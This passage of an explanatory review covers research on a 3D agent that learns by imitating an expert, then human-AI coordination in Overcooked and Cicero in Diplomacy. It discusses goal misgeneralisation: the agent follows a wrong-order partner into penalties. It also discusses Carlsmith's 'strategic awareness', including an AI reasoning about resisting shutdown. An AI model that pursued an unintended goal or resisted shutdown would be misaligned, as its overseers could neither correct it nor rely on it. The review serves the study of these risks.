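Unlike such a world, GoalCycle3D hides the order of the spheres, so the expert's behaviour is evidence about a part of $s$ that the agent can't see. The agent also uses a neural network instead of a table. A network gives similar outputs in similar situations, so an agent that learns to follow the expert in one world may also do so in another.

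Borsa and colleagues' results fit the first part of this argument. When their learner saw the whole grid and the goal, the teacher made no difference to its final performance. When the learner had only a narrow view, the teacher helped even if the goal was visible from nearby, because the teacher's path showed the learner where to look.

### Measuring what the expert contributed

A high score does not show that an agent learned anything from the expert, since it may have worked out the order by itself. The researchers therefore run the same agent under three conditions. The expert is present for the whole episode, absent for the whole episode, or present for the first half only. If the agent's scores are $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{solo}}$ and $A_{\text{half}}$, and the expert's own score is $E$, the cultural-transmission metric is

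$$CT = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}}{2} - A_{\text{solo}}\right).$$

Here are three cases with an expert that scores 20:

| Agent | Expert present throughout | Expert absent | Expert leaves halfway | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Follows but does not remember | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The second agent earns nothing after the expert leaves, so it gets half the expert's score in the last condition. Its two scores with the expert average 15. Subtracting its score alone, which is 0, and dividing by the expert's score of 20 gives $15/20 = 0.75$.

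The metric can give the same value to very different agents. An agent that scores 0 in all three conditions has a CT of 0, like the competent independent agent in the table. An agent that scores 15, 0 and 15 has a CT of 0.75, although it evidently remembers the order and follows less efficiently than the pure follower. The researchers acknowledge that the metric does not separate following from memory well, and they measure memory separately.

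They calculate the metric on the training tasks and on "probe tasks", which they keep out of training. In the probe tasks, the expert is a recording of a person playing the game.

### What the training needs

The agent learns with MPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous movements. Bhoopchand and colleagues identify five further ingredients: memory, an expert, expert dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. Their initials give the agent its name, MEDAL-ADR. To find out what each ingredient contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each version from ten random starts. Except when testing automatic domain randomisation, they used worlds 20 metres wide with five spheres and very few obstacles.

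The memory is a recurrent network with 512 units. When the researchers replaced it with a non-recurrent network of the same size, the agent scored zero. This is a little surprising, because an agent needs no memory to follow an expert it can see. Borsa and colleagues' learner made use of its teacher even without a memory, as long as it saw the whole grid. Expert dropout may explain the difference, since the expert was out of sight for much of training.

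Without an expert, the agent also scored zero. It learned to avoid the spheres, which makes sense if entering them at random loses points. Expert dropout and the attention loss have no function without an expert, so this version is reinforcement learning with a memory. Its score shows how hard the game is for an agent that explores alone.

The attention loss trains the network to keep track of the expert. From the contents of the memory and the agent's current action, a small additional network predicts the expert's position $(x, y, z)$ relative to the agent. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the true position,

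$$L_{\text{att}} = |\hat x - x| + |\hat y - y| + |\hat z - z|,$$

and it is zero while the expert is hidden. The true position comes from a sensor that the agent's policy never has access to, so the finished agent doesn't need this sensor. Predicting the expert's present position worked better than predicting a past or future one. Without the attention loss, the agent treated the expert as background noise and scored zero.

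This result qualifies the claim by Bhoopchand and colleagues that an agent can learn cultural transmission "purely from individual reward". The researchers had to add a second training signal, with ten times the weight of the main loss, that directs the network's attention to the expert. The reward itself includes no term for imitation, so the agent still has to discover that the expert is worth following. Borsa and colleagues' agents learned from an expert without such a signal, but in much simpler grids.

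In expert dropout, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a small probability $p$ at every step of an episode. If $p$ is 20/1800, the expert stays visible or hidden for 90 steps at a time on average and switches about 20 times in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that has only learned to follow has nobody to follow while the expert is hidden, but one that remembers the order can keep earning points.

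An agent trained without dropout scored higher early in training because it could always rely on the expert. But it remained dependent on the expert, and agents trained with dropout reached a higher CT on both training and probe tasks. The DeepMind researchers treat the version without dropout as the previous state of the art because it closely resembles the method of Ndousse and colleagues. However, this version is their own agent without dropout, so they did not compare against Ndousse and colleagues' original agents.

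### From following to independence

The researchers watched these abilities develop in a simple setting, a flat, empty world with four spheres. (The world was 16 metres wide according to the preprint and 20 according to the journal article.) They describe four phases in one representative training run:

1. Exploring. The agent learns to move and to make sense of its observations, but its score hardly improves.
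2. Following. The agent learns to trail behind the expert, and its CT rises to 0.75, the value for a pure follower.
3. Remembering. The agent continues the cycle when the expert disappears. Its CT approaches 1 and its score keeps rising.
4. Becoming independent. The agent's CT falls back towards 0 while its score continues to rise, because it now does well without the expert too.

In the fourth phase, the agent tries spheres and infers the order from the rewards. With four spheres, a player that understands the rules can do this with at most one mistake. Suppose it enters the red sphere and then the blue one. If blue is wrong, blue must be opposite red in the cycle, so the order is red, green, blue, yellow, or the reverse. If blue is right, the player can try green next, and if green is wrong, yellow must come after blue. An expert can therefore save such a player at most one point and a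 short detour. The agent eventually outperformed the bot, which always walks through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge is enough to score.

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as a bridge to this kind of experimentation, because agents trained without an expert never reached it. By following the expert, an agent experiences long runs of correct choices that it would hardly ever produce by chance. The evidence for this is weaker than it could be, however, because the agents without an expert in the published comparison had trained with five spheres. Five spheres have 12 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one, while four have only three. A player that chooses at random also breaks even with four spheres but loses points with five. A fairer test would train agents with and without an expert in the same four-sphere worlds.

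### Keeping the expert useful

An agent that works out the order by itself no longer needs to learn from others. The researchers wanted an agent that does learn from others, so they set out to prevent the fourth phase by using automatic domain randomisation, which makes the training tasks more varied and difficult as the agent improves. OpenAI had used the same technique to train a robot hand.

In the full version, the technique controls seven properties of a task: the width of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacle, two measures of how bumpy the ground is, the speed of the bot, and the probability $p$ of expert dropout. Each property has a range from which the game draws its values. Some of the tasks fix one property at the edge of its range, and the researchers measure the agent's CT there. They widen the range by one step if the average is above 0.85 and narrow it if the average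 is below 0.75. For example, every world starts out 20 metres wide. Once the agent's average CT in these worlds exceeds 0.85, the upper limit rises to 21 metres, and it can eventually reach 32.

The researchers use CT because scores are hard to compare across tasks. In a larger world, the spheres are further apart, so even a perfect player visits fewer of them in an episode. CT adjusts for this by dividing by the expert's score, which is also lower in larger worlds.

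To test the idea, the researchers first let the technique control only the width of the world. The upper limit grew from 16 to 37 metres, and the agent's CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run. They explain that the expert must always know something useful that the agent does not. As the worlds grow, the agent faces unfamiliar tasks in which exploring alone takes longer, so learning from the expert remains the better option.

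The rule makes the tasks easier when CT is low, but a low CT can mean either that the agent is failing or that it has become independent of the expert. Easier tasks are the wrong response to independence because they make the expert even less useful. The method therefore depends on widening the ranges during the third phase, before the agent has learned to do without the expert.

Training with all seven properties took more than 300 hours. At about 4 million steps an hour, that is at least 1.2 billion steps, a little more than the billion that the Melting Pot agents trained for. For about the first 100 hours, the agent stayed in small, simple worlds, until its CT passed 0.75. The ranges of the properties then began to widen, at different times. CT on the probe tasks dropped when this began, and the widening paused until the agent recovered at around 150 hours.

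The researchers compared this curriculum with two alternatives, again using ten random starts for each, and tested the agents in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start learned hardly anything. Agents that trained on the full range of difficulty throughout, in no particular order, reached about half the CT of agents with the adaptive curriculum. Variety therefore helps, but the order of the tasks also matters.

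Bhoopchand and colleagues call their five ingredients a minimal "starter kit" for cultural transmission in GoalCycle3D. Simple worlds don't require all five, since the agent learned to follow and remember there without the adaptive curriculum. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the curriculum as a way to maintain the behaviour as tasks become harder. They think the attention loss might also be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a more powerful learning algorithm. They expect expert dropout to be essential elsewhere too, because without it agents did not learn to recall a demonstration even in a grid world.

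## What the imitating agent remembers, generalises and copies wrongly

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested how long the finished agent remembers a demonstration, using an episode of ten 900-step trials. The expert shows the order of the spheres during the first trial and is absent for the other nine. Nothing resets between trials, including the agent's memory. Training episodes lasted 1,800 steps, so the test is five times as long as any episode the agent had trained on.

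After the expert left, the agent continued to visit the spheres in the right order and kept scoring well for several trials. The version trained without expert dropout could not do this even in its first trial without the expert. The tests used four spheres, although the best agents had trained only with five.

Every lap takes the agent through the correct order again and earns it a point at each sphere, so its own recent experience can refresh its memory. Its continued success therefore doesn't show that it can remember a demonstration for thousands of steps. The hard part is probably the first lap after the expert leaves. An experimenter could measure how long the memory of the demonstration itself lasts by holding the agent still for a few hundred steps before letting it continue.

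### New worlds, new games and clumsy experts

In the tests of generalisation, an expert bot is present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900. The measure is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score over all 1,800 steps}}{\text{expert's score over its 900 steps}}.$$

An agent that follows the expert perfectly and then forgets everything scores 1, and one that also remembers perfectly scores 2. If the expert earns 12 points, and the agent earns 11 while the expert is present and 7 afterwards, the agent's normalised score is 1.5.

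The adaptive curriculum had widened the training tasks, but not to their limits. The researchers tested values inside the range that the agent had experienced and values up to about 20% beyond it:

| Property | Range in training | New values in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the world | 20 to 26 metres | 18 to 19 metres, and up to 31 |
| Number of spheres | 5 | 4 and 6 |
| Tall obstacles per 100 square metres | 0 to 2.6 | up to 3.1 |
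| Speed of the expert bot | 9.0 to 13.7 | 7.2 to 8.6, and 13.8 to 16.4 |

The agent followed and remembered across most of these settings. Its score fell gradually as the world grew, while obstacles made little difference until they were much denser than in training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also tested harder ground and harder obstacles together. When both were well beyond the training range, the agent still followed almost perfectly but no longer remembered, so its normalised score dropped below 1. The journal article changes one property at a time and keeps the others at their easiest, so its tests could not reveal this failure.

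Large worlds are difficult because each lap takes longer, so the agent sees fewer laps before the expert leaves and has to remember each one over more steps. The researchers think more training, a larger memory and longer training sequences might all help.

The difficulty of a game also depends on how often the shortest route through the spheres crosses itself. With five spheres, the agent remembered perfectly regardless of the number of crossings. It also remembered well with four spheres, and with six when the route had no crossings. On six-sphere routes with more crossings, it could still follow the expert but remembered less.

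The agent is very unlikely to have got these results by memorising routes in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues estimate that five spheres in a 32-metre world can be placed and coloured in about 3 million ways, even on a coarse grid of 25 places. Training in such a world would have used at most 50 of these arrangements and the evaluation 12, so the chance of any overlap is about 1 in 5,000.

Only the 2022 preprint reports what happens when the expert changes. The agent coped with a range of speeds and dropout probabilities, and with random noise in the expert's movements, which it had never met in training. It could work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could still succeed by following the expert at 50%. Beyond that, the expert moved too erratically to be useful. Even a noisy expert still headed for the right spheres, so this experiment tests whether the agent can learn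 from a clumsy expert, which is a much smaller problem than learning from a mistaken one.

### The same direction every time

A correct order earns the same reward in either direction, so the researchers could use a test from the study of animal imitation. The test dates to a 1965 experiment with budgerigars. Half of the subjects see one solution to a problem and half see another. If the subjects mostly use the solution they saw, they probably learned it from the demonstrator.

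In pairs of episodes, the expert went round the same spheres in opposite directions. Over 1,000 trials, 100% of the agent's correct, completed laps went in the expert's direction.

An agent that had worked out the order for itself should have gone the other way about half the time, so the perfect consistency is strong evidence that the information came from the expert. The figure counts only laps that the agent completed correctly, so it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeded. The consistency is also a little less remarkable because an agent that starts by following the expert is already going in the expert's direction and would lose a point by turning back.

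Plots of single episodes support the same conclusion. The agent could not solve the task without the bot. When the bot demonstrated an order and then left, the agent continued with that order, whether it was correct or wrong.

### A path, an order or an aim

These results don't show whether the agent learned a path across the ground, the order of the coloured spheres, or what the expert was trying to do. In an ordinary episode, all three lead to the same behaviour.

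Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish memory of a path from memory of the order of the spheres. To test this, they suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears, while keeping the order in which they must be entered. Suppose the expert has shown red, blue, green, yellow, and the red and green spheres then swap places. An agent that remembers a path will walk to where the red sphere used to be and enter the green one. An agent that remembers the order will look for the red sphere in its new place. Neither version of the paper reports the result of such a test.

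Some existing results suggest that the agent remembers more than the expert's exact path. It recalled a good route after watching an expert whose movements were 30% noise, and the human experts in other tests varied their paths from lap to lap. However, an agent could still smooth out small deviations and remember only a rough path.

Remembering the order would not show that the agent models the expert's aim either. Testing that would require a case where what the expert does differs from what it is trying to do. For example, an experimenter could put a barrier in front of the green sphere, so that the expert bot heads for the sphere, fails to get in and disappears. An agent that understood the bot's aim should go to the green sphere once the barrier is gone, even though it never saw the bot enter it. The agent had little reason to develop this ability in training, because the expert always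 had the same aim as the agent and always achieved it.

The researchers note that people also imitate one another's beliefs, desires and intentions, and say it is unclear whether this kind of training could lead an artificial agent to do the same.

### One person's recordings

The journal article's abstract describes "real-time imitation of a human in novel contexts", but the measured tests used recordings of a human. A member of the research team, who knew the correct order, played each test task alone. The researchers then replayed these movements as the expert, and switched off collisions so that the agent could not knock the recorded player off course.

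Unlike the bot, the person in the recordings took a few seconds to get oriented and varied the route from lap to lap. The person also saw the world through a first-person camera and steered with a keyboard, while the agent did neither. In empty worlds with four spheres, the agent's cultural-transmission score with these recordings reached 0.85, where 1 means that it both follows the demonstration and remembers it. The score was lower with five spheres. In the ten-trial test, the agent also continued for several trials after a human demonstration.

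All the demonstrations in both the preprint and the journal article came from a single player, so they cannot establish that the agent would learn from people in general. The player was also skilled and went almost straight from sphere to sphere. Someone new to the game might stop to look around, try a wrong sphere or give up on an obstacle.

A recording also cannot react to the agent. A person who notices a follower may slow down, wait at a corner, go back to show a step again, or try to shake the follower off. The tests therefore provide no evidence about how the agent would respond to someone who reacts to it.

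### What the memory records about the expert

The researchers tested whether the agent's memory held information about the expert. They ran the trained agent for 200 episodes in which the expert disappeared at a random moment, and recorded the 512 numbers in the memory at every step. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the expert was present. The classifier gives each neuron's number a weight, and the researchers called neurons with a weight above 0.05 social neurons. A few social neurons accounted for more than 90% of the total weight, and their activity changed sharply when the expert left. An agent trained without the attention loss had no social neurons.

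To check the result, the researchers replaced the social neurons' values in the recorded data with random ones and measured how well the classifier could still detect the expert. In a separate test, they did the same with all the other neurons. Because the agent was not playing during these tests, they can show which neurons the classifier relies on but not whether the agent's policy relies on them. The preprint's caption claims agreement across ten runs on how much the neurons matter for "task performance", a phrase that is missing from the journal version.

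Researchers could test the policy by changing the social neurons during play. If they set these neurons to the values they take when the expert is absent, while the expert was still in view, the agent might stop following and continue from memory. The kitchen agent PIP went through a comparable test.

Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the social neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency", but this claim goes well beyond the evidence. The agent's sensors already distinguish players from objects, so the network does not have to learn that the expert differs from objects. The attention loss also trains the memory to track where the expert is. One would expect this training to produce a neuron that registers another player's presence, and the neuron would presumably respond in the same way to a player's body drifting without purpose. If it responded differently to a purposeful player, the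 case for a notion of agency would be stronger.

The researchers also describe a goal neuron, using "goal" to mean a sphere. They found it by looking for neurons whose activity varied in a distinctive way over an episode. It fires as long as the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the agent is following the expert or has earned a point, so its activity reflects the agent's own position rather than what the expert wants.

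### Following a partner into penalties

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the same agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The anti-expert stayed for the whole episode, and the agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next, losing more and more points. Its final score was far below that of a random policy, though it still navigated around obstacles as skilfully as before.

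The agent's inputs include its last reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. With five spheres, an anti-expert's penalties even reveal the correct order. Suppose that order is red, orange, yellow, green, blue and back to red. The anti-expert goes from red to yellow, then to blue, then to orange, and loses a point on each move. The first two penalties rule out red and blue as neighbours of yellow, so yellow must lie between orange and green. The last two rule out yellow and orange as neighbours of blue, so blue must lie between red and green, which leaves only one possible cycle. A player that understood the rules would know the whole order after three penalties, with a score of −2, while one that keeps following the anti-expert has −8 after ten spheres.

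Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The intended goal here was to visit the spheres in the rewarding order. The agent's behaviour in the new situation fits the goal of imitating its partner. During training, the two goals called for the same actions, because the partner was always right, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. If $\theta_1$ is a set of network weights that pursues the right order and $\theta_2$ is one that imitates, then

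$$\text{score}(\theta_1, \text{training}) \approx \text{score}(\theta_2, \text{training}),$$

and only a test with an unreliable partner separates them. Which of the two emerges depends on the learning method and on chance.

The reward function was correct, so this case differs from specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in what its designers reward. It also differs from a loss of ability, as when the researchers turned the agent's observations upside down and it got stuck in one place. That failure is less harmful, since an agent that stands still loses nothing.

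Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs well at that goal without further training. They do not claim that the network represents the goal "imitate". They do require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, and they count it as capable if a little further training would be enough to make it perform well at that goal.

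It is debatable whether the anti-expert test meets this requirement. The ideal agent would notice the penalties and start to explore, but this agent could not find the correct order when it was alone, and its curriculum was designed to keep it dependent on an expert. Perhaps it followed the anti-expert partly because it had no alternative plan. (It could still have stopped entering spheres.)

An episode plotted in the preprint is better evidence on this point. The bot demonstrated the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent kept following the bot, even though this meant giving up an order that had been earning points. If the bot had left instead of switching, the agent would very probably have continued correctly from memory, as it did in the recall tests. This is only one episode, and the journal article omits this condition.

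Training may even have taught the agent to respond to penalties in the wrong way. The expert was never wrong during training, so a penalty while the expert was present nearly always meant that the agent had strayed from the expert's route. The best response was to follow more closely.

### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues say the failure is unsurprising in an agent that has met only near-perfect experts. They propose training it with more varied experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own. An agent trained this way should learn to decide what to learn from whom and when to explore alone, which is called selective social learning. The preprint mentions further experiments on how an expert's reliability affects learning, but both versions of the paper present the remedy as a proposal.

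Shah and colleagues have evidence from other games that more varied training can help prevent goal misgeneralisation. In one game, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they switched to apples. More varied training also prevented goal misgeneralisation in the platform game CoinRun.

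How many unreliable partners would an agent need to meet? Suppose that a fraction $w$ of partners always choose a wrong sphere and the rest always choose a right one. An agent that follows everyone earns an average of

$$(1-w) - w = 1 - 2w$$

points per sphere. If 10% of partners are unreliable, blind following still earns 0.8, and an agent that picks its partners perfectly can gain at most another 0.2. If half are unreliable, blind following earns nothing. A few bad partners may therefore provide only a weak incentive to be selective, while too many could make it hard to learn to follow in the first place.

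The curriculum would also need a new yardstick. The cultural-transmission metric divides by the expert's score, which is negative for an anti-expert. Suppose the anti-expert scores −8, and the agent scores −8 whenever it has seen the anti-expert and 0 when it is alone. Its CT is

$$\frac{1}{-8}\left(\frac{-8 + (-8)}{2} - 0\right) = 1.$$

That is the value for perfect cultural transmission, so the curriculum would count blind copying of mistakes as success and make the tasks harder. An agent that sensibly ignored the anti-expert would have a CT of 0.

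Even a well-designed mixture covers only the kinds of unreliability that its designers thought of. Shah and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, because a system can depend on features of the world that never change during training without anyone noticing. In one hypothetical example, an AI assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends in restaurants, then keeps booking restaurants when she would rather have a video call. The imitating agent similarly depended on the expert being honest and competent, which was always true in training, and nobody noticed. An agent trained with noisy experts and anti-experts might still trust an expert that is right for 900 steps and then misleads it.

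Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person what to do when the models disagree. One model might predict that it is best to follow the partner, and another that it is best to follow the rewarding order. The two would disagree at the first penalty. But a system that requires full agreement may be too cautious to do much.

Bhoopchand and colleagues note that animals rely more on social learning when their environment is uncertain or variable, and that people tend to prefer copying prestigious individuals when they have several to choose from. Their agent never has to choose whom to copy, because each episode has only one expert.

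### From one generation of agents to the next

The method needs an expert. In GoalCycle3D, the researchers could write a bot with the solution built in, but they note that this may be impossible in harder domains. They suggest training agents in generations, where each generation serves as the experts for the next. If each generation learned its predecessors' skills and added a little, abilities could accumulate, much as human culture does.

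An agent that only copies cannot add anything, and it will pass on its teacher's mistakes. The tests with wrong demonstrations suggest that this agent would do so faithfully. For improvements to accumulate, later agents need to find them and drop what does not work. The simpler agent surpassed its expert only once it stopped depending on the expert, and the final agent's curriculum was meant to prevent that independence.

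Cook and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* that abilities accumulated over generations when training balanced learning from others with learning alone. The resulting agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

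## From modelling game agents to modelling people as strategic actors

Almost all the co-players so far have been programs, and the one person the imitating agent followed appeared only in a recording. Some researchers want agents that can model people because such agents would make better assistants. Others worry about AI systems gaining power that nobody meant them to have, and the important property for this concern is what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

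### More than predicting a co-player

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a planning system as strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real world. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Roughly, the system should answer certain questions as well as people do, such as what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and it should plan with the same models it uses to answer them.

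AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, fails this test. It plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A language model that could answer the questions would also fail if it never used its answers to make plans.

The watcher in the berry field could pass all four parts of the earlier yardstick and still have no strategic awareness. It might know what the walker wants, believes and expects, but it would know nothing about computers, money or off switches. A system with strategic awareness would almost certainly need a model of people. To work out what would happen if it resisted a shutdown, it would have to predict whether its operators would notice, how they would interpret the resistance and what they would do next.

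Predicting people well is not enough either. Carlsmith lists predicting human responses among the tasks that do not seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI systems had reached when he wrote.

The argument that game-playing agents are on the way to strategic awareness has four premises:

1. Shared worlds reward agents for modelling each other.
2. The models extend to agents that were not part of training.
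3. The models come to include the other agents' aims, beliefs and reactions.
4. The models carry over to people.

Even if all four are true, they support only the conclusion that the system would model people. The system would still have to learn what power over people would lead to.

### When it pays to model others

Agents can often do well with a fixed policy. The Melting Pot agents that had apparently learned simply to defect scored highly even among bots that retaliate. In zero-sum games, an agent can in principle play well without any model of its particular opponent, by choosing the action with the best worst case:

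$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_b u(a, b).$$

Here $b$ is the opponent's reply and $u$ is the agent's payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and heads for the outcome worth 8 points to both players, but the human's mistake leaves them with 1 point, the worst possible result.

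Carroll and colleagues suggest that agents trained only against other AI agents can beat human experts at games like Go because opponents who play worse than those the agents trained against only make the task easier. A model of the opponent could still increase an agent's winnings, as in the rock-paper-scissors games, but the agent can win without one.

The premise therefore holds only in some shared worlds. It held in the kitchen game of Mon-Williams and colleagues, where partners had different strengths and the agent could influence who did which job. Most dealings with people are more like that game than like Go, because people vary a great deal and their mistakes often cause problems for those who work with them.

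### Playing with strangers, and modelling them

The new co-players that researchers use to test an agent often come from the same family as those in training. Researchers tested ToMnet on new agents from the three species it had trained on, and its predictions got worse when they tried a different species. A person differs from the training agents much more than another species of agent does.

Wider training can help agents do better with strangers without necessarily improving their models of those strangers. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* demonstrates this with a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. They earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green cells and lose 1 point every step. The two green cells, one up and one down, are equally far away, so self-play again produces conventions that fail with new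 partners. An agent trained with a variety of partners can learn to go up when the other goes down, but it fails when the cells move because it has practised on only one layout.

The paper's own method, cross-environment cooperation, does the opposite. The agent trains only with itself, but the starting positions and green cells change in every episode. A perfect player needs three steps to reach its cell and then earns 2 points a step for the other 97, which on a scale where 2 points at every step counts as 1 is

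$$\frac{97 \times 2 - 3}{200} = 0.955.$$

The agent scored 0.931 on a layout it had not trained on, with partners from other training runs. It had trained only with itself, so it cannot have learned from experience how partners differ. The paper attributes the result to varied worlds, which push agents towards general norms of cooperation. A norm such as "take the free cell" requires an agent to see where its partner is heading, but not to remember anything about that partner. An agent can therefore generalise to new partners without a richer model of them.

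The evidence on aims, beliefs and reactions comes from different systems. Raileanu and colleagues' agents inferred a partner's goal but assumed that the partner already knew theirs. ToMnet predicted how agents with false beliefs would act, but it never acted itself. Agents in the opponent-shaping work learned to exploit the way co-players adapt, possibly without representing what those co-players expected. Each of these abilities arguably appeared once training gave the system a use for it, so it is reasonable to guess that a sufficiently demanding world might produce all of them in one agent, but none of these experiments tested this.

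### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues created Overcooked-AI, the kitchen game from earlier sections, to study how agents cooperate with people. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate human play by behavioural cloning, then trained a reinforcement-learning agent with this network as its partner. They used the other half to train a second imitation network, which stood in for people in simulated tests.

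The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, trained by self-play, in a population of other agents, or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. In some cases, a person and this agent did significantly better than two people.

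The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people can learn an agent's habits and work around them. In the smallest kitchen, for example, people could see that the agent stuck to one route and keep out of its way. A good team score may therefore depend as much on the person learning to predict the agent as on the agent's model of the person.

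The agent trained with the human model behaved effectively, but it did not learn about the particular person it was playing with. Its training partner was a rough average of many players. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a later agent could have several human models and pick the most likely one during play. They also point out that the cloned partner never adapted, so their agent had no chance to learn that people adapt.

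Recordings of people are expensive to collect. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that doesn't need them. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starts and saved each one at three points: before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. This gave 96 partners with different conventions and levels of skill. The final agent trained with all of them while their weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn to adapt to them.

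The agent did much better when its training partners included clumsy early versions as well as fully trained ones. Paired with a network that imitated human play, its team delivered 10.6 soups an episode, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the team delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model. Participants also preferred it to each of the other agents. However, the human model was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers set aside for testing. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training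 with a model built from very little human play, but not that human data is unnecessary.

Strouse and colleagues also found that people often stood still, which self-play agents rarely encounter in training, and that the Fictitious Co-Play agent was the best at moving around them. Like people, it divided its work almost evenly between two pots, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

This agent had a memory and had trained with many kinds of partner, the conditions under which partner models emerged in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments. It may well have learned something about each person during a game, but soups, preferences and movements can't show whether it did or whether its habits simply suit most people. Swapping the human player halfway through a game would be a better test. If the agent had adjusted to the first player's habits, it should make characteristic mistakes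 with the second until it adjusted to the new player.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered whether playing with the human model had helped simply by exposing the agent to more kinds of situation. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play would then be enough. *Cross-environment Cooperation* ran this kind of experiment six years later, training agents only by self-play for 3 billion steps, with a generator that can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ different solvable kitchens. With real people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated them as more cooperative than agents trained with any of the other methods.

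An agent can therefore learn to cooperate well with people in the kitchen game by training only with itself, without any human data. This supports the idea that cooperative behaviour carries over from artificial partners to people, but it weakens the inference that an agent that cooperates well must have a model of the person. *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original game inadequate for benchmarking coordination with new partners. The game is also a poor test of strategic modelling, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and want the same thing, so they have little opportunity to hold false beliefs and no reason to hide their plans.

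### Negotiating with people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They can hide their plans from each other, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Researchers at Meta described Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, in *Science* in 2022.

Cicero used the board position and its conversations with the players to predict what each player would do, and it planned its own moves in response to these predictions. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan, such as a proposal for a joint attack, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would harm Cicero's position.

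The predictions had to avoid two mistakes. If Cicero assumed that everyone played like a self-play agent, it would misjudge people, as the kitchen agents did. If it only imitated past human play, it would expect people to repeat common moves even when a much better one was available. Its planning method struck a balance:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q_i(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\tau_i(a)$ is how likely a person in player $i$'s position would be to choose action $a$, according to a network trained on human games. $Q_i(a)$ is the action's value given what the other players will probably do, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose people in a certain position support an ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the predicted probability of an attack is $0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e)$, or 40%.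 With $\lambda = 0.02$, which gives much more weight to self-interest, it rises to 97%.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Unlike the kitchen agents, Cicero used an explicit model of people to choose its moves. The model covered their aims in the game and how they might respond to the current proposals. But it was shallow in that Cicero considered conversations only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not plan for how a message might affect another player's trust later in the game, which diplomats and good human players think about constantly.

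Cicero also only partly supports the argument from game agents. It learned how people play and talk from records of tens of thousands of human games, so it shows that a system can model people when it has data about them, but not that models learned among artificial agents carry over to people. And although Cicero planned strategically to gain territory, it modelled nothing outside the game, and neither did AlphaGo.

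### Learning about people from text

Large language models learn about people from text, without playing games with them. Their training text describes how people bargain, take offence, keep secrets and lose elections. It also covers computers, companies and off switches, which grid worlds lack. Language models could therefore learn from text what power over people would bring about, which the argument from games leaves out. If strategic awareness emerges in AI systems, text may well contribute more to it than multi-agent games.

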